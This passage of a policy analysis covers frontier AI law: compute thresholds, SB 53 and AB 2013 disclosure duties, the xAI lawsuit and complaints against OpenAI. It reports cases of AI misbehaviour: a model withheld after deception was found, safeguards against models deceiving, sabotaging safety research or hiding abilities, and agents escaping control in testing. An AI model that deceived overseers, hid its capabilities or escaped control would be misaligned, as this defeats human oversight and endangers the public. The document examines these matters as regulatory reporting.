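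Under Executive Order 14409, the government could examine the model before release only if OpenAI took part. Officials with access to the model might have found the deception themselves.

California's law was already in force, but it requires a transparency report only when a model is deployed, and this one never was. OpenAI might have mentioned the model in its quarterly summaries of risk from internal use if it had used the model in-house and assessed the catastrophic risks of doing so. The model wouldn't have appeared on New York's register of companies, even if that had opened a year earlier, or on the pre-release register that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

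OpenAI may have behaved responsibly here by holding the model back after finding a fault. But withholding the model didn't delete the weights, and someone could still steal them or use them inside the company. Article 52 doesn't require a developer to tell the Commission that it has shelved a model as unsafe, even though officials would then have the most reason to ask who can still run it.

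## Deciding who is covered

Whether OpenAI had to notify anyone about GPT-6.1 Astra depended partly on the model's training compute, which the company hasn't published. The frontier laws of California and New York, and the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models, all use training compute to determine which developers they cover.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers would rather base coverage on how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, as Larkfield did. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that compute takes little effort to calculate and that a developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. A compute threshold also exempts most small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about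 $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using an optimistic rental price and leaving out staff and earlier experiments.

Compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute generally reduces a model's prediction errors, which generally makes it more capable and so able to cause more harm, but there are exceptions at every step. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models worth examining. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. A crude filter is easier to accept for a reporting duty than for a ban, since a developer wrongly caught by it mostly faces extra paperwork.

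The rule of thumb that Larkfield used to estimate compute from its model's design is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model's weights. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so only these active parameters count. Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold.

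Larkfield's 100,000 chips, at an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, would reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The European Commission accepts a compute estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30%. A provider could properly estimate 8 × 10^24 operations and end up using 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. It therefore has to keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if it learns that the model will cross the threshold.

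### The thresholds in force

| Where | Threshold | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^23 operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Whether a model probably counts as general-purpose |
| EU | More than 10^25 operations | Whether the law presumes systemic risk |
| California and New York | More than 10^26 operations | Whether a general model is a frontier model |
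| California and New York | More than 10^26 operations, and over $500 million in revenue the year before | Whether the developer has the heavier duties |

The EU's thresholds leave some room for judgement. The Commission says that a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, although it passes the first test. A provider can also contest the presumption of systemic risk, which is based on the model matching the most advanced ones. The Commission expects that standard to rise, and the provider of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations could now argue that its model is far behind the best. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

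The American threshold excludes general models that fall below it, however capable they are. For example, a general model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model in New York.

A model trained only on genetic sequences is probably too narrow to meet New York's definition or the EU's test for general-purpose models, even if it could help someone design a virus. President Biden's order, unlike New York's law, set a lower threshold for such models. Heim and Koessler reported in July 2024 that one model was estimated to have crossed it.

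The revenue test leaves a different gap, because it doesn't count money raised from investors. A start-up that had raised $3 billion, sold nothing and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have only the lighter duties. The test is meant to spare small companies, but a company that can pay for such a training run could easily afford to write a safety framework. New York also exempts the Empire AI research consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

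EU law can cover a model that a company uses only in-house. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that built its own large model to decide on loans would be covered. A developer that used an unreleased model only to research its successor could still argue that it wasn't covered.

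### What counts as training

Two developers can use the same number of chips for the same time and still report different totals, depending on which work they count. New York counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations in the main training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning qualifies, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, the main training run. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training, and that developers fine-tune models so often that keeping a running total would be a burden. Fine-tuning also added little compute, usually around 1% of the amount used in pre-training and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

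That last argument has weakened. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported that industry observers put later training at 10 to 20% of the total and that many expected its share to grow. New York's broader count now looks like the better choice, although a developer has to add to the total each time it updates a model.

The EU's count is broader still, because the Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This covers the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of helper models that score answers.

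New York's law doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate its training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU's method, but in New York the developer could argue that only the first figure counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same threshold could answer such questions differently, so a model would be covered in one state but not another. They also expect some developers to choose whichever method keeps them just below the threshold.

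### Hard cases

#### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, often on the large model's answers. The small model can inherit much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. In the EU, the compute used to train the large model doesn't count toward the small one's total.

Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the American threshold. If a larger model with 1 trillion active parameters wrote one trillion of those tokens, the EU would add about 2 × 10^24 operations for the writing (two per parameter per token). The total would be 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. If the larger model wrote all 10 trillion tokens, the writing alone would take 2 × 10^25 operations, and the small model would be covered. The EU's rule therefore covers distillation on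 a huge scale but not versions that use less computation.

A developer that distils its own model may find it harder to avoid coverage, because the Commission treats what a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model. This is hard to reconcile with counting the small model separately, so it is unclear which rule applies. A rival that distils the model from outside has a much simpler case for not being covered.

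OpenAI's o1-mini is a real example of this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and that it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They cite a Microsoft paper that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, though that figure may be wrong. At that size, it would have needed roughly 170 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

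#### Compute spent when a model is used

Since o1, developers have built models that work through a problem at length before answering. The same model often does better when it has more time, so its abilities depend partly on how much compute a user is willing to pay for. None of this compute counts towards the thresholds, because it doesn't change the weights.

Someone can also run many copies of a small model together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a system of hundreds of small models is safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. There is no good reason to assume so, but it's hard to see how a compute threshold could include such a system, because the developer doesn't know before training how many copies its customers will run, or for how long. And if future models keep learning while people use them, it will become difficult to distinguish training from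 use.

#### Open-weight models that others alter

Anyone can modify a model once its developer publishes the weights. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a general presumption, with the details assessed case by case. If the original posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and its provider must notify the Commission.

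For the model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the modifier's threshold would be 4 × 10^25. Training it on another 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/60,000 of that threshold. Yet such a small modification could undo much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The one-third rule suits its main purpose of not burdening every business that adapts a model, but it is a poor indicator of whether a modification is dangerous. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

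If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company could therefore face a stricter test because the original developer kept its figures secret.

New York's law has no specific rule for companies that modify existing models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, which most naturally refers to the developer's own compute. On that reading, a company that lightly modifies another's frontier model would not be a frontier developer. A regulator could argue otherwise, because the definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later changes. But it would be odd if that meant every business that fine-tuned a large open-weight model had to report to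 the state.

Open-weight developers can also try to stay out of the EU by clearly excluding it from their model's distribution and use. A company that then builds the model into a product there becomes the model's provider instead, even though it might know little about how the developer trained it.

### A fixed threshold as methods improve

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The table shows how much compute they would need after two years if efficiency rose threefold each year (ninefold overall) or sixfold each year (36-fold overall).

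| Compute needed at the start | After two years at 3x a year | After two years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, a developer could use a training run well below even the EU threshold to match a model that had only just met the American one.

Neither rate is reliable enough to write into a law. The gain depends on the task and on which improvements are counted, and a method that saves a lot of compute in a large model may save little in a small one. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that an improvement made after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Counting or omitting one such improvement could shift the result by roughly one to three years. Errors also compound, so the two rates in the table differ by a factor of four after two years and 16 after four years.

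Leading developers usually stay above the threshold as efficiency improves, because they tend to use the savings to train a better model. Heim and Koessler noted that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The threshold therefore continues to cover the newest flagship models, but it increasingly misses models trained with less compute that can do what the flagships did a year or two earlier. This is tolerable if the aim is early notice of new dangers, but it is a poor fit for dangers that were already serious in the older models.

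It isn't obvious that lawmakers should respond by lowering the threshold. Chips are also getting cheaper. In the data Heim and Koessler used, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that pace, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $36 million in 2026, so more and smaller companies can cross a fixed threshold. If most models just above it prove harmless, that would be a reason to raise it.

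The Commission can change the EU's thresholds without a new act of Parliament, but it has been slow to decide. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

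### Capability thresholds

Compute matters only because it is a rough indicator of what a model can do, so a law could set its threshold by capability instead. For example, a developer might have duties if its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. This approach would work if capabilities indicate danger better than compute does, tests can measure them, and the results arrive early enough to be useful.

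Capabilities are the better guide, though an imperfect one, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. But capabilities are harder to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that researchers still disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to detect them. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 have made it harder to doubt that some models can do serious damage, but a legal threshold also needs an agreed test and a cutoff score.

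Timing is a bigger problem. A dangerous capability may appear only during training, so the developer can't use it to decide whether to give notice before training starts. A capability threshold could also discourage testing, because a developer that never tested for the capability would have no result to trigger its duties.

Heim and Koessler propose using both compute and test results. Compute determines who must run tests, and the test results determine which safeguards are necessary. A developer can't escape the rules by declining to test, because the duty to test depends on the amount of compute, which it knew before training began. The EU's system works roughly like this, and the Commission can also designate less compute-intensive models that the compute threshold misses.

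### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to stop using models to decide who is covered. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Training compute is a poor guide to danger and is getting worse, and nobody has found a better technical measure.
2. Some of the danger comes from how a company behaves, whichever models it has.
3. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.
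4. Regulators can identify those companies by how much they spend.

They conclude that the law should cover large AI developers as companies. Their sample rule would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

The hard cases only partly support the first premise. Compute is a poor way to rank models by danger, but it is good enough to pick out most of the largest new ones, which is all Heim and Koessler expect of it.

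The second premise is the most persuasive. A developer could let a spy steal a training method that would allow a hostile state to build its own powerful model, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Neither failure depends on the properties of a particular model. A rule about the company also avoids arguments over when an update becomes a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report regularly on any major new capabilities it finds, and separately on decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. Under this approach, OpenAI would have had less to gain from arguing that GPT-6.1 was only a further version of GPT-6.

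The third premise seems right for the next few years, because Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms building frontier systems. But it could fail quickly if distillation or better methods let small firms catch up. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule might then miss dangerous models, and admit they have no very good answer for regulating those models. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own.

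On the fourth premise, accountants are used to measuring spending, but someone still has to define which spending counts. The sample rule covers work on models meant to show reasoning comparable to that of typical humans, and companies could dispute which salaries, chips and failed projects belong in that category. These disputes would resemble the ones over training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries, but they say courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. New York similarly counts affiliates' revenue.

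The next table applies the rules to four invented developers, assuming that each sells its model in the EU.

| Developer | EU systemic-risk duties | Heavier duties in California and New York | $1 billion spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no sales, $3 billion in research spending and a model at 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue, $150 million in research spending and a model at 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
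| Small laboratory with $40 million in research spending and a distilled model at 5 × 10^24 | Only if the Commission designates the model | No | No |
| Firm that makes a small, harmful change to an open-weight model | Probably not | Probably not | No |

The spending rule would catch the start-up that the revenue test misses, but it would not address distilled or altered models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed design, in which a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations would have duties covering its wider conduct. California and New York have already adopted similar designs. The simplest improvement would be to apply the heavier duties to a frontier developer that meets either the revenue test or a spending test.

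### How many models and developers are covered

There appears to be no official public count of models above 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but there are independent counts for the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, when the Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be.

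Far fewer models had crossed the higher thresholds in July 2024. Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported passing 10^25, and several others that outsiders estimated had passed it. They knew of no model officially reported above 10^26. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The number of companies is smaller, since one developer may have several models. The US Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of zero to 15 companies is still a useful guide to the scale of the American rules, but it isn't a current count.

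Outsiders can only roughly estimate the compute used to train a closed model. Its developer usually keeps the number of parameters and training tokens secret, so outsiders rely on clues such as the size of the developer's data centres. Suppose they can establish only that a developer used 50,000 to 200,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, ran them for 40 to 120 days, and achieved 30 to 50% of that speed. The total could be anywhere from about 5 × 10^25 to 10^27 operations.

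An estimate that loose can show that a model has passed the EU's threshold, but not whether it has passed the American one. This uncertainty may not matter much for the flagship models of 2026, because they are likely to be well above 10^26 and their developers have little reason to deny it. It matters more for smaller closed models, where an outsider may not be able to tell whether a missing report is a violation or was never required.

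## Disclosure to the public

Under California's SB 53, Larkfield, the fictional developer, had to publish a frontier AI framework and a transparency report. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a public summary of a model's training data. New York's publication requirements are nearly identical to SB 53's, and the EU has its own form for training data summaries.

| Document | Who publishes it | When | When it must change |
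|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | It stays on the developer's website | Yearly review; new version within 30 days of a material change |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | All frontier developers; only large ones add risk summaries | At or before deployment | With each substantially modified version |
| Training-data documentation (AB 2013) | Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians | Before the public can use the system | With each substantial modification |
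| Training-data summary (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models | When the model goes on the EU market | Every six months, or sooner after a major change, if the provider keeps training the model on new data |

### What the framework must cover

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. The company must explain how it defines the level of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies at that level, and how it uses outside testers. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights, responds to critical safety incidents, draws on recognised standards and makes sure its staff carry out the plan. The remaining subjects are how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, how it handles the danger that a model in internal use evades oversight, and how it will update the framework.

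SB 53 lets the developer choose how it "approaches" each subject and only requires it to describe that approach. A company that seldom uses outside testers could probably comply by saying so. The law doesn't require an official to approve the framework before it takes effect. Two companies could therefore both comply with frameworks as different as these invented examples.

| Subject | A vague entry | An entry that outsiders could check |
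|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | "We assess whether our models could meaningfully assist with biological weapons." | "A model crosses the line if novices who use it complete 20% more steps of a harmless practice task than novices with a search engine." |
| Outside testers | "We involve third parties where appropriate." | "Two outside laboratories get three weeks with each new model before release." |
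| Safeguards | "We apply proportionate mitigations." | "We release the model only if neither laboratory gets round its safeguards in 200 hours." |

In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 makes reporting mandatory but doesn't set a standard test or format.

### What the transparency report must cover

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report contains little more than basic product information and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add more informative material, including risk summaries and a summary of any other steps they took to follow the framework.

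A developer must issue a new report for each "substantially modified" model, but it largely decides which changes are substantial, because its own framework must explain how it decides. Suppose Larkfield improves its model every month. If its framework counts only a new main training run as a substantial modification, Larkfield could release twelve updates in a year without a new report. The attorney general could still argue that some of those updates were substantial, but the statute has no fixed measure like the 20% rule that McKernon and colleagues proposed for their register.

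According to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state in confidence.

### Redactions and omissions

SB 53 allows a developer to redact trade secrets, security details, and anything else it must withhold to protect public safety or national security or to comply with another law. The developer must explain each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, but SB 53 gives readers no procedure for challenging one. The developer must also keep the full text, which an investigator could later compare with the published version.

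Leaving something out of a summary is easier than redacting it, because a summary is supposed to be shorter than the original. Suppose Larkfield runs twelve tests of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, and one gives a worrying result. If the summary says that "most tests found no significant increase in risk", Larkfield has redacted nothing and has no redaction to explain. The sentence could still be illegal if it is misleading.

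### How a promise becomes enforceable

A large developer has a legal duty to comply with the framework it publishes. No law requires Larkfield to give outside laboratories three weeks with each model. But if it promises three weeks in its framework and releases a model after one, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The state would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone relied on the promise.

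SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Nor may large developers mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The wording doesn't limit this ban to the required documents, so an executive could break it in an interview.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework. If Larkfield fails to follow its own framework because it honestly and reasonably misread it, it may avoid a penalty for saying it complied, but it has still breached that duty.

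Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. Under an earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, outside auditors would have checked each year, starting in 2030, whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not include these audits, so the attorney general depends on complaints, employees who come forward and his own investigators. According to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain, the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

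### Changing the promise

A developer can avoid breaking a promise in its framework by changing the framework first. Suppose Larkfield wants to release a model on 2 March but hasn't arranged the outside tests its framework promises. On 1 March it deletes the promise. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public might not see the change until 31 March, four weeks after the release. The statute doesn't say which version applies in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that the published version still bound Larkfield on 2 March, and that seems the better reading, because otherwise the public couldn't know which promises were in force. Larkfield could avoid the argument by publishing the change a day before the release.

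Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy is built around documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. In effect, Anthropic withdrew part of a commitment about how it would act and offered to disclose more information.

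SB 53 would have allowed this change even if the pledge had been part of the framework that Anthropic has to publish in California. A developer must justify a material change, but the law doesn't define what counts as a sufficient justification, and fear of falling behind a rival might be enough. Employees and journalists can still compare the two versions, because the developer has to publish changes. This duty is weakest for a pledge to pause, because the company is most likely to want to drop the pledge just when it would have to honour it.

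### Summaries of training data

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so even a small company has to comply if Californians can use its chatbot. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, according to a CalMatters summary. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court's description of the main duty, which is to post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that addresses twelve topics. These include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

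These summaries are more useful to authors, photographers and people worried about their privacy than to people worried about a catastrophe. A biosecurity specialist might want to know whether a developer had removed research on dangerous viruses from the training data, but a high-level summary could easily leave this out.

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training data, even if the model is well below the threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission released a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers describe the public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data they used, and how they respected copyright holders' refusals to have their work used for training. For scraped websites, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken,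 though small companies can give a shorter list.

Suppose Larkfield scraped four million domains. In California, it might write that it used publicly accessible web pages, some of them copyrighted, and that it is still collecting more. In the EU, it would have to name 400,000 of the domains. A newspaper could look for its website on that list, so the EU summary would be much more useful to it. A small blog might be among the 3.6 million domains left off the list, and its owner could not tell from the summary whether it had been scraped.

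### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

#### Trade secrets

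The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without fair compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. xAI argued that its datasets and the ways it uses them are "valuable precisely because they are not public". If so, publishing them would destroy their value.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that a pesticide maker's confidential data could be property. But it found no taking where the company had submitted data to get a product registered, knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose it. California can argue that xAI likewise knows the disclosure conditions when it offers its chatbot, Grok, to Californians. xAI has a stronger counterargument for its older models, since AB 2013 also covers systems released before the law existed.

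CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets. The objection has some moral force, but a collection can be a trade secret even if every item in it came from someone else. The amount of detail disclosed matters more. A description like "publicly accessible web pages" tells rivals and authors almost nothing, while a list that helped authors find their work would also tell rivals something about where to look for data. The state therefore has to show that the same summaries are harmless to xAI and useful to everyone else, which is hard.

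#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more lenient when a law makes a business state facts about its own product. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can often require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome.

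The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, sided with California. It argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. That argument fits well with questions that have factual answers, such as whether a dataset contains personal information.

SB 53 looks easier to attack on this ground than AB 2013. It requires large developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, and many people in the industry disagree about how serious that risk is. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report their policies on contested categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as contested. California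 could reply that SB 53 lets each company set its own danger thresholds and doesn't require it to agree that its models are dangerous. That reply seems reasonable, but a win for the state on AB 2013 wouldn't guarantee one on SB 53.

#### Where the case stands

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). The law firm Jones Walker stresses that he decided only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional. Developers have to comply in the meantime.

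xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its May brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Outside groups filed briefs for California in July, including one from a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups with Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. At that point, CAIDP expected an opinion later in the year. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, so for at least two of xAI's main competitors the disclosure seems to have been tolerable.

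### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest-running measure of what AI companies disclose, scores developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The score reflects how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by Bommasani and colleagues, scored ten developers, with an average of 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported an average of 58, with scores up by six or seven points in each of the three areas. The researchers suggested that the index itself was helping to drive the improvement. But only 14 of the 19 developers they contacted provided reports. The other five may well have been more secretive, so the average probably overstates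 the industry's transparency.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average then fell to 40 and describes this as a deterioration, but part of the fall could come from changes in the index. The first edition said that later ones would adjust the indicators, and the set of companies can also change. If ten companies kept a score of 58 and five newcomers scored 4, the average would drop to 40 even though no company had become more secretive. The three averages are therefore weak evidence of a trend, but better evidence that developers left a lot undisclosed just before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect.

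Companies tended to publish the results of their tests for capabilities and risks. They disclosed less about how they had run the tests, whether outsiders took part, whether anyone could repeat them, and whether test questions had appeared in the training data. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, placed in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. If they are right, a published ranking can improve the worst disclosures without producing very good ones.

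### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

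OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project doubted that the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the field in completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

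If the framework clearly required the safeguards, OpenAI broke it, and good faith is no defence to that charge. If the wording was ambiguous, a court would have to choose a reading. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that wrote it. The same approach would make sense here, because companies would otherwise benefit from drafting their frameworks badly. The safety report may also have changed the framework instead of clarifying it. OpenAI would then have had to publish the changed framework with a justification, and the timing problem in Larkfield's case would arise.

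The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. There appears to have been no official finding on the allegation since, so developers still don't know how the state would interpret an unclear framework.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, chiefly over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it failed to follow its own internal policies.

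Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The larger number is OpenAI's own count, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish incidents, so failing to disclose the rest wouldn't in itself violate the law's publication requirements. The state has a stronger argument if OpenAI's general assurances were misleading.

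According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California's suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack.

The suit shows what remedies a state can seek under older laws for misleading safety claims. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if both OpenAI companies were liable, it would take 200 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. SB 53 is simpler to use when a company breaks a published promise,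 because the state doesn't have to prove that the company's conduct was unfair or that the public was likely to be misled.

### Candour and boilerplate

The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is good evidence that people can learn something useful from published documents. Within about a week of the model's release, a small group had compared its safety report with OpenAI's framework and raised a specific objection. Few customers would have made that comparison, but one group was enough to bring the question to reporters and the attorney general's office.

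The Midas Project could object only because OpenAI had been fairly specific. OpenAI had named a risk level, linked safeguards to it and rated its own model as having reached it. It had also admitted that it lacked a definitive test for autonomy. A company that wanted to avoid such complaints could promise "appropriate" safeguards, set a higher threshold for safeguards or say less about the limits of its tests. SB 53 would allow all of this as long as the company didn't mislead anyone.

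SB 53 requires developers to keep to safety plans they choose themselves. The most conscientious developers take the greatest legal risk because they promise more, so the law gives developers a reason to write boilerplate. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and keep to it. He meant that OpenAI should have found it easy to comply, but the low minimum also makes it easy for developers to promise less in later plans.

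Companies also have a reason to be specific, since one whose framework is much vaguer than its rivals' will attract criticism. If large developers behave as they seem to in the transparency index, most will publish documents that are respectable but not very revealing. Lawmakers could make the documents more informative by requiring more facts about each test, because facts are harder than promises to replace with general language. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't explicitly require them to explain their methods or reveal any overlap between test questions and training data.

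Overlap between training and test data can make a safety test almost meaningless. Suppose Larkfield trains its model to refuse 1,000 dangerous requests and then tests it on the same 1,000. The model refuses 990, and Larkfield reports a 99% refusal rate. An outsider who rewords the requests might get answers to 300. Larkfield's figure is accurate, but a reader would know to distrust it only if Larkfield disclosed that it had trained the model on the test requests.

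## Confidential reports to regulators

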